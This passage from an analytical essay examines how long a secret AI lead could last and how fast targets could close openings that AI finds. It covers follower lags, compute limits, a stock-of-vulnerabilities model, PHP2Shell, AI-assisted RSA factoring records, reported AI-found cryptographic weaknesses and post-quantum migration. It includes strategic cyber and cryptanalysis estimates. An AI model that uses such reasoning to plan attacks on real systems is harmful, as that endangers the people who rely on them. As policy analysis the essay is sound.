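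All these lags measure the age of the closed model that a follower has just matched. That age equals the time the follower will need to match today's best model if everyone improves steadily, but not after a sudden jump. AISI found that the best open model of June 2026 was four months behind on short exercises, because it matched models from February. Those models came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump those two made.

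The lags also run from one public release to another. Let L be the lag between the leader's release of an ability and the follower's. If the leader had the ability for a months before releasing it, and the follower for b months, then

lag in having the ability = L + a − b

With L = 4, a = 3 and b = 1, the leader had the capability six months before the follower. This calculation assumes that the leader released something. After a release, followers know what is possible, can test the product and can train on its answers. Followers get none of this help when a system is truly secret, so the published lags are a poor guide to how long it would stay ahead. They better estimate how long a lead lasts once the leader starts selling the system.

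### Inside the companies

Outsiders know little about the gap between the models that companies use internally and those they sell. METR, which tests AI models, has charted the scores of some of Anthropic's internal models but could publish few details. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) compares two of these with public models that appear to be earlier or later versions of the same system. The pairs were 1.6 to 1.7 points apart on METR's scale, which dprkay equates with three weeks of progress. This is one reader's interpretation of a chart, and it doesn't rule out that a company has a different model that is further ahead.

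In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since 2022. Pretraining is the first stage of training, and the loss measures how badly a model then predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Their chart includes an internal model, which they excluded from the trend fit.

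Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Pachocki thought it more urgent for developers to agree on common safety measures. In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve in return. Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers rarely share such data, and that the loss leaves out everything a model learns in later training. A rival could therefore learn from the curve how quickly the other company was improving, but not what its finished models could do.

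A developer may also limit who can use the strongest version of a model. Anthropic released a later model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked dangerous work in biology and computer security. Claude Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners. This arrangement makes some abilities harder for rivals to distil, though each additional partner could leak them.

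### Would a lead last?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the classic argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He compared the leading project's lead over the next one with the time an AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past technological races, the nearest follower was typically a few months to a few years behind. If the AI's rise took days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before anyone else had started. If it took decades, several projects would probably advance together. Bostrom thought a rise lasting months or a few years could lead to either outcome.

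Recent versions of the argument rely on AI helping to build better AI. Epoch AI expects developers with more chips to be able to run more copies of their best models as researchers, which could widen their lead within a few years. The faster fall in OpenAI's loss is what one would expect early in such a process. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that public models are quickly getting better at the kinds of work AI research requires.

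Faster research does not by itself make a lead last longer, however. Suppose that a follower repeats everything the leader does after a six-month delay, and that the leader's AI then doubles the speed of its research. Over the next six months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. The follower's research then doubles in speed too, so the lead is still six months, but the gap in ability is twice as large.

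The lead will also grow in months only if something stops the follower from repeating the leader's steps at the same speed. Tighter secrecy could do this, because if a developer stops selling its best model, followers can't get its answers or learn what it can do. Governments may also restrict access. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* records that in 2026 companies released several models only to selected organizations, and that American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and the restricted version of Mythos.

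Past leads give some support to those who expect quick diffusion. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that the leaders' "moat is shrinking". By yaroslavvb's measure, open models went from almost ten months behind around December 2024 to less than four in 2026. But the evidence is mixed. Epoch AI found that the average general lag rose from three months to four, while AISI found that the lag in hacking, which was between six and ten months in 2025, had narrowed.

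OpenAI's lead is a more informative case because its rivals had similar resources. nostalgebraist argues that the apparent acceleration of the whole field in 2024 was really OpenAI pulling ahead, and that Anthropic later sped up in the same way and overtook it. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help its staff write code. If nostalgebraist is right, a method spread and the lead ended after about a year. If the agents were responsible, Anthropic may be starting to build the self-reinforcing lead that Bostrom described. The scores alone are not enough to decide between these explanations, because we would expect a rise in late 2025 under either one.

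Based on this record, a secret lead over another large American developer might last from a few weeks to about a year, and one over Chinese developers from a few months to somewhat more than a year. These are guesses from leads that were mostly public. A lead would last longer if it came from a discovery that nobody else was close to making.

### Computing power

A rival that steals a model's weights, which can be copied in hours, still needs chips to run them. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If a rival with a tenth of the holder's chips stole its best model, it could run only about a tenth as many copies. Each copy would be as capable a researcher as the holder's, but the rival would fall behind again if progress depended on how many copies were doing research.

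Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers have stayed behind mainly because they have less computing power, and that they are unlikely to close much of that gap in the next two or three years. American export controls limit the chips they can buy, although they can rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, and China is still behind in making its own. Beyond a few years, the forecast depends on how fast China's chip industry improves. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

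Falling costs weaken this barrier. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the leading ones within about a year. AISI compared two models on hacking exercises that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. These figures show how fast a known ability becomes cheap to use, but not how long a rival would need to develop a secret one or how much it would have to spend on research first.

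A shortage of chips also matters less for some purposes than for others. A long attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and an estimated $46 with Z.AI's. A state that stole a model good at finding flaws could use it against its most important targets even if it could never run enough copies to win a research race.

### What using a lead gives away

German experts doubted that the Poles had built a machine large enough to attack Enigma, and rivals in AI are similarly unsure which expensive ideas are worth trying. Epoch AI suggests that when one developer makes a breakthrough, others work hard to repeat it because they now know it can be done. The holder of a secret AI system therefore has to hide both the method and the fact that the system works. The leak about Mythos revealed that fact before Anthropic was ready.

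How much a holder reveals depends on how it uses the system. A company that sells access lets its rivals test and distil the model. A state that uses the system to break into computers may leave traces, but the victims could attribute a successful attack to skilled people, much as the German navy blamed radar and spies. Using the system for internal research reveals the least, because outsiders see nothing until the results appear. The holder could also present those results as the work of its staff.

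Such discretion would be expensive for a private company, because it has to pay for its chips, and customers and investors want to see what they are paying for. A state could fund a secret project for years, but it would still need large data centres, a lot of electricity and scarce researchers, whose colleagues would notice when they disappeared from public work.

Saving an AI lead for a crisis is also riskier than saving the ability to read a cipher that the target shows no sign of replacing. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, a holder should wait only if the advantage would probably last while unused. If several rivals are working on the same problem, one of them may match the secret system within months, even if its holder never uses it.

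## How fast targets could close the openings an AI finds

After the German navy changed its U-boat cipher in February 1942, Hut 8 needed ten months and a captured codebook to read the signals again. A state with an AI system that is good at finding weaknesses might recover much faster, because the system could look for a new opening whenever a target closed one. An opening here means any weakness, in a cipher or the software around it, that lets someone read protected messages or enter a computer. How long the advantage lasted would depend on whether the AI found openings faster than the target closed them.

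### A model of discovery and repair

The holder of an AI system can use, on average, as many openings at any time as the system finds each month multiplied by the average number of months before somebody closes one. If the system finds ten a month, the holder has 60 when each lasts six months and 10 when each lasts one month. These numbers are an illustration, since only the holder of a secret system could measure the real ones.

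If discovery stops and every remaining opening is equally likely to close each month, the stock halves in about 0.7L months, which is a little over four months in the first case and three weeks in the second. Before AI, the software flaws in RAND's sample lasted 6.9 years on average, so a group that found one a month would eventually have held about 83.

A holder interested in one particular target needs only one opening that works against it. Many will not work, because the target doesn't use the software concerned. Suppose a counts only the openings that do work against this target, and that the AI finds them at random times. The chance of having at least one at any moment is

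1 − exp(−aL)

| Usable openings found per month | Average life | Average stock | Share of the time with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 months | 60 | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 1 month | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 1 month | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 6 months | 0.6 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 1 month | 0.1 | 10% |

When the AI finds ten usable openings a month, a target that repairs them six times as fast gains almost nothing. To keep the holder out 90 per cent of the time, the target would have to close each opening within about eight hours. When usable openings are rare, the same speed-up cuts the holder's access from 45 per cent of the time to 10 per cent. Faster repair helps most when a target also runs little software and checks it well, because the AI then has fewer openings to find.

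The model assumes that an AI finds openings at a steady rate and that each opening closes independently. In practice an AI may find the easy flaws first and then slow down, although programmers keep adding new code with new flaws. A target can also close many openings at once by replacing a whole system.

L has three parts: the time until a defender discovers the flaw, the time to write a repair, and the time until the target installs it. Suppose these take four months, one month and one month. If AI cuts the first two to a week each, L falls from six months to about one and a half, and installation makes up two-thirds of it. AI does much less to shorten installation, because someone has to find the affected machines and risk interrupting the work they do.

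### The PHP repairs of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in. According to The Next Web, security researchers had reported the flaws after auditing PHP with OpenAI and Google models. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) gives their severity as 9.2 out of 10 and quotes an estimate by the security firm Wiz that 70 per cent of the internet was affected.

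The finders and PHP's developers had planned to publish the details and the repairs together, but the details leaked first. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers were trying to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the repairs came out. They may have learned of the flaws from the leak or found them with similar tools.

Attacks on a much larger scale began shortly after the repairs came out. This is a common problem, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the repair changed. The comparison helps attackers target people who haven't installed the repair, and AI can speed it up too.

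Installation was slow even for operators who acted the same day. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them trying to work out whether they ran PHP, where to get the repaired version and how to tell that it had arrived. Some had PHP inside products they had bought from other companies. *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Cisco, Fortinet, Red Hat and others had to publish advice about their own products. The repaired versions covered PHP 8.2 to 8.5, so operators of the many servers running outdated versions might have had to upgrade before they could install the repair.

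The defenders seem to have avoided mass break-ins. SC Media UK reported on 26 October that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but that nobody had reported successful mass attacks. The lack of reports is weaker evidence about spies than about criminals, because a criminal who takes over thousands of servers soon attracts attention, while an intelligence service that breaks into a few ministries' servers and leaves quietly may not.

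The dangerous period lasted four or five days from the first recorded attempt for a careful operator, but it could last years for someone running an old, forgotten server. A single average for L doesn't show this difference, and a holder trying to get into a particular government's systems would look for the forgotten servers.

After the two flaws were closed, Fadilpašić (2026) reported another serious one on 26 October in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*. PHP did not rush out an emergency fix for it.

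### The RSA records of September 2026

RSA is one of the main methods for exchanging keys and signing documents online. An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes p and q. Anyone who can factor N into p and q can calculate the private key. The company that sold RSA published challenge numbers so that outsiders could test how large a number they could factor.

The factoring record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced that he had factored a 260-digit (862-bit) challenge number (Cook 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic published the factors of an 896-bit number (Weis 2026, *RSA-896*). Lu had used Cognition's coding agent, Devin, and Weis had used Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on idle graphics chips (GPUs), according to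 *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic 2026). The second record took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*), which means roughly 1,100 chips working at once.

The work needed by the best known public method, the number field sieve, grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, or about 900 GPU-years, which 10,000 chips could finish in about a month. A 2,048-bit number would take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit one. The formula is crude and ignores memory requirements, but its results are consistent with Weis's view that many organizations with large data centres could now attack 1,024-bit keys, and with Ivezic's view that 2,048-bit keys remain out of reach of ordinary computers.

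Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that in November the company's agents, working with cryptographers, found even cheaper ways to factor 1024-bit RSA keys and forge signatures.

A state that had secretly learned to factor 1,024-bit numbers would have had a codebreaking advantage over anyone still using such keys. The public factoring records threatened that advantage by warning all its targets at once. Hall's *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* describes how Lu's post, which mentioned "good old pencil and paper", went viral. The warning was easy to believe without trusting his account of the method, because anyone can multiply the two factors and see that the answer is right. The German navy had no such way to check the warning it received in August 1943.

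Factoring records rise only a few dozen bits at a time, so targets have some warning before longer keys become breakable, but a new mathematical idea may come without warning.

### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government, and NSA and two other agencies had already disclosed the discoveries on 2 December, adding that they posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

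The secret had lasted for months. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) dates the private conversations between the companies and the government to the summer. He writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Neither the companies nor the government named the affected ciphers, so outsiders tried to identify them. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, suspected elliptic-curve ciphers with 256-bit keys, which protect much of the web. His analysis, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, relies partly on the algorithms NSA told operators to look for. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that NSA's earlier guidance already required larger curves and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so NSA's list might have looked the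 same without any discovery.

Hurst's objection weakens Valsorda's inference but does not rule out his conclusion, which has some other support. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, a common 256-bit curve, was "broken". Cryptographers call a curve broken if any attack on it takes less work than it was designed to require. The best public attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. One that took 2¹⁰⁰ would break the curve in this sense, though no computer could carry it out. Schneier's source and the companies could therefore both be right.

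Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third, even one outside the United States, could probably do the same. NSA nevertheless asked American companies to stop looking. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic paused its research in October and Google in November, and that OpenAI also paused. NSA was also considering security clearances for people doing such research and a "first look" at important findings.

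One argument for the pause is that China might steal the research, a fear VandeHei attributes to intelligence officials. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. But the joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The headline of *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) includes a blunter quote, "No way to maintain a monopoly over math".

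In the model, a pause lowers the number of openings that American companies find. It does not close existing openings or affect the number that foreign laboratories find. A pause makes most sense as a short measure while targets make repairs, because a long one would leave defenders unaware of weaknesses that a rival might discover.

The "first look" poses a different problem, because NSA both protects American ciphers and breaks foreign ones. If only NSA knew of a weakness for a time, it could read foreign messages or warn the public, but a warning would also reach its targets. Soghoian asks whether NSA knew of the weaknesses before the companies found them, which only people with access to classified information can answer.

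### The move to post-quantum encryption

Governments were already planning to replace RSA and elliptic curves, because a large enough quantum computer could break both. The replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, run on ordinary computers and depend on different mathematical problems. According to the joint statement, the newly found weaknesses do not affect these replacements.

The replacement began slowly. NIST started choosing the new methods in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024, according to *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a page from the NIST-run NCCoE. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out NIST's plan for withdrawing the old ones. The dates below come from *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography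 After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026), *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) and the joint statement.

| What has to change | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google's own systems | 2029 |
| US federal systems: exchanging keys | 2030 |
| US federal systems: digital signatures | 2031 |
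| RSA and elliptic curves under NIST standards | Discouraged after 2030, forbidden after 2035 |

Several of these dates are now earlier. Otto notes that an executive order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own migrations to take several more years. According to Soghoian, NIST (2026) promised an even faster timetable on 3 December.

Deadlines are easier to find than measurements of progress, but NSA's instructions suggest that much of the work remains. NSA told operators to list the public-key algorithms they use, and an organization that still needs such a list has hardly started. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, add that NSA wanted operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that protect ordinary websites.

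### Messages already recorded

NSA warned in December that adversaries were already storing encrypted information to decrypt later, as the United States did before Venona. In the model's terms, an opening in a recorded message never closes, even if the target later changes its cipher.

Suppose a ministry changes its encryption in 2030 and a rival learns to break the old method in 2035. A message from 2029 that has to stay secret for ten years will be exposed for the last four. Each year the ministry delays the change also adds a year of messages to the rival's store.

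Forward secrecy, which protects recorded traffic if someone steals a server's long-term key, would not help here. The two computers use the same vulnerable mathematics to agree on each temporary key, so a rival that could solve the mathematical problem could recover that key from the recording. The rival would still have to solve it separately for each connection, so it might be limited to the most interesting ones if each solution took a lot of computing.

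Digital signatures are less urgent than key exchange, because an attacker who learns to forge them in 2035 can't deceive a computer in 2029. So it makes sense that the federal deadline for key exchange comes first.

### Could an AI break the replacements too?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results about lattices, including a new attack for quantum computers. Two of the main new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on these mathematical structures. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, finds that against the actual standards the attack would need vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) concludes that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

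The results show that the security of such schemes could grow more slowly with their size than cryptographers had believed, and CIRG expects improved attacks. It advised continuing the transition, since a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far less effort. It also recommended hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each scheme had a 10 per cent chance of failing within ten years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1 per cent. That chance would be higher if one AI system were good at attacking both.

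CIRG's other main recommendation was to design systems that let operators replace ciphers quickly. This would shorten L for weaknesses nobody has found yet, whereas switching to one new cipher removes only the openings in the old one.

### Who gains when defenders have the same tools

Software makers can use an AI system to find flaws in their own code and fix them before release, which leaves fewer for anyone else to find. They can also search programs already in use. A state with a secret stock of zero-days could lose many of them this way, even if no one else knew it had them.

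How much the holder loses depends on how far its AI is ahead of defenders' tools. Suppose the AI finds ten openings a month. Defenders' weaker tools find eight of these and close them in a month, while the other two last six months. At any one time the holder then has 8 × 1 + 2 × 6 = 20 openings, instead of the 60 it would have if all ten lasted six months. Only its own AI could have found 12 of those 20. As rivals catch up with the AI, defenders will probably get comparable tools, and openings like those 12 will start to close faster too.

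However, defenders may not get all the tools that attackers have. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards hinder attackers who rely on the two companies' products, but they could also hinder an honest engineer who wants to test a cipher, and they would not affect a foreign state with its own model.

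The biggest gains should go to companies that can find a flaw and update every customer's device themselves. Small organizations gain less, because attackers can learn from a published fix where to look before a part-time administrator has installed it. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that changing ciphers will be hardest for critical infrastructure and for organizations without enough money or staff.

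Some equipment can't be fixed quickly. Hurst notes that intelligence agencies and military commands may have to keep communications systems running for decades. NSA's advice included deciding what to do about equipment that cannot accept updates. Replacing it may mean buying new hardware and testing it with everything it connects to. Soghoian warns that a rushed change could cost far more than a planned one and take important systems out of service.

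Openings in Bitcoin are harder to close because only a wallet's owner can move its coins to a safer type of address. If the owner has died or lost the key, nobody can move them to safety. Hours after NSA's warning, 50 bitcoins moved to newer addresses from each of four wallets that had been inactive since the network's first year, according to a report quoted by Tsai.
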